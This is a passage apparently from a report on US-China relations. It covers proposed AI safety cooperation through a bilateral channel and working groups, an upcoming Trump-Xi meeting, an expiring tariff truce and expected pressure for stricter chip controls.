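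Others see more room for small steps. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a Tsinghua University scholar, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating. McGuire is probably right about any agreement that requires inspections or slowing the AI race. But the two governments could agree on reporting thresholds and staff for the channel without trusting each other much more, since both would lose from a misunderstood accident.

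Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main issues left to settle are the tariff cuts and the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. A new Congress takes office that month after Democratic victories in the midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips.
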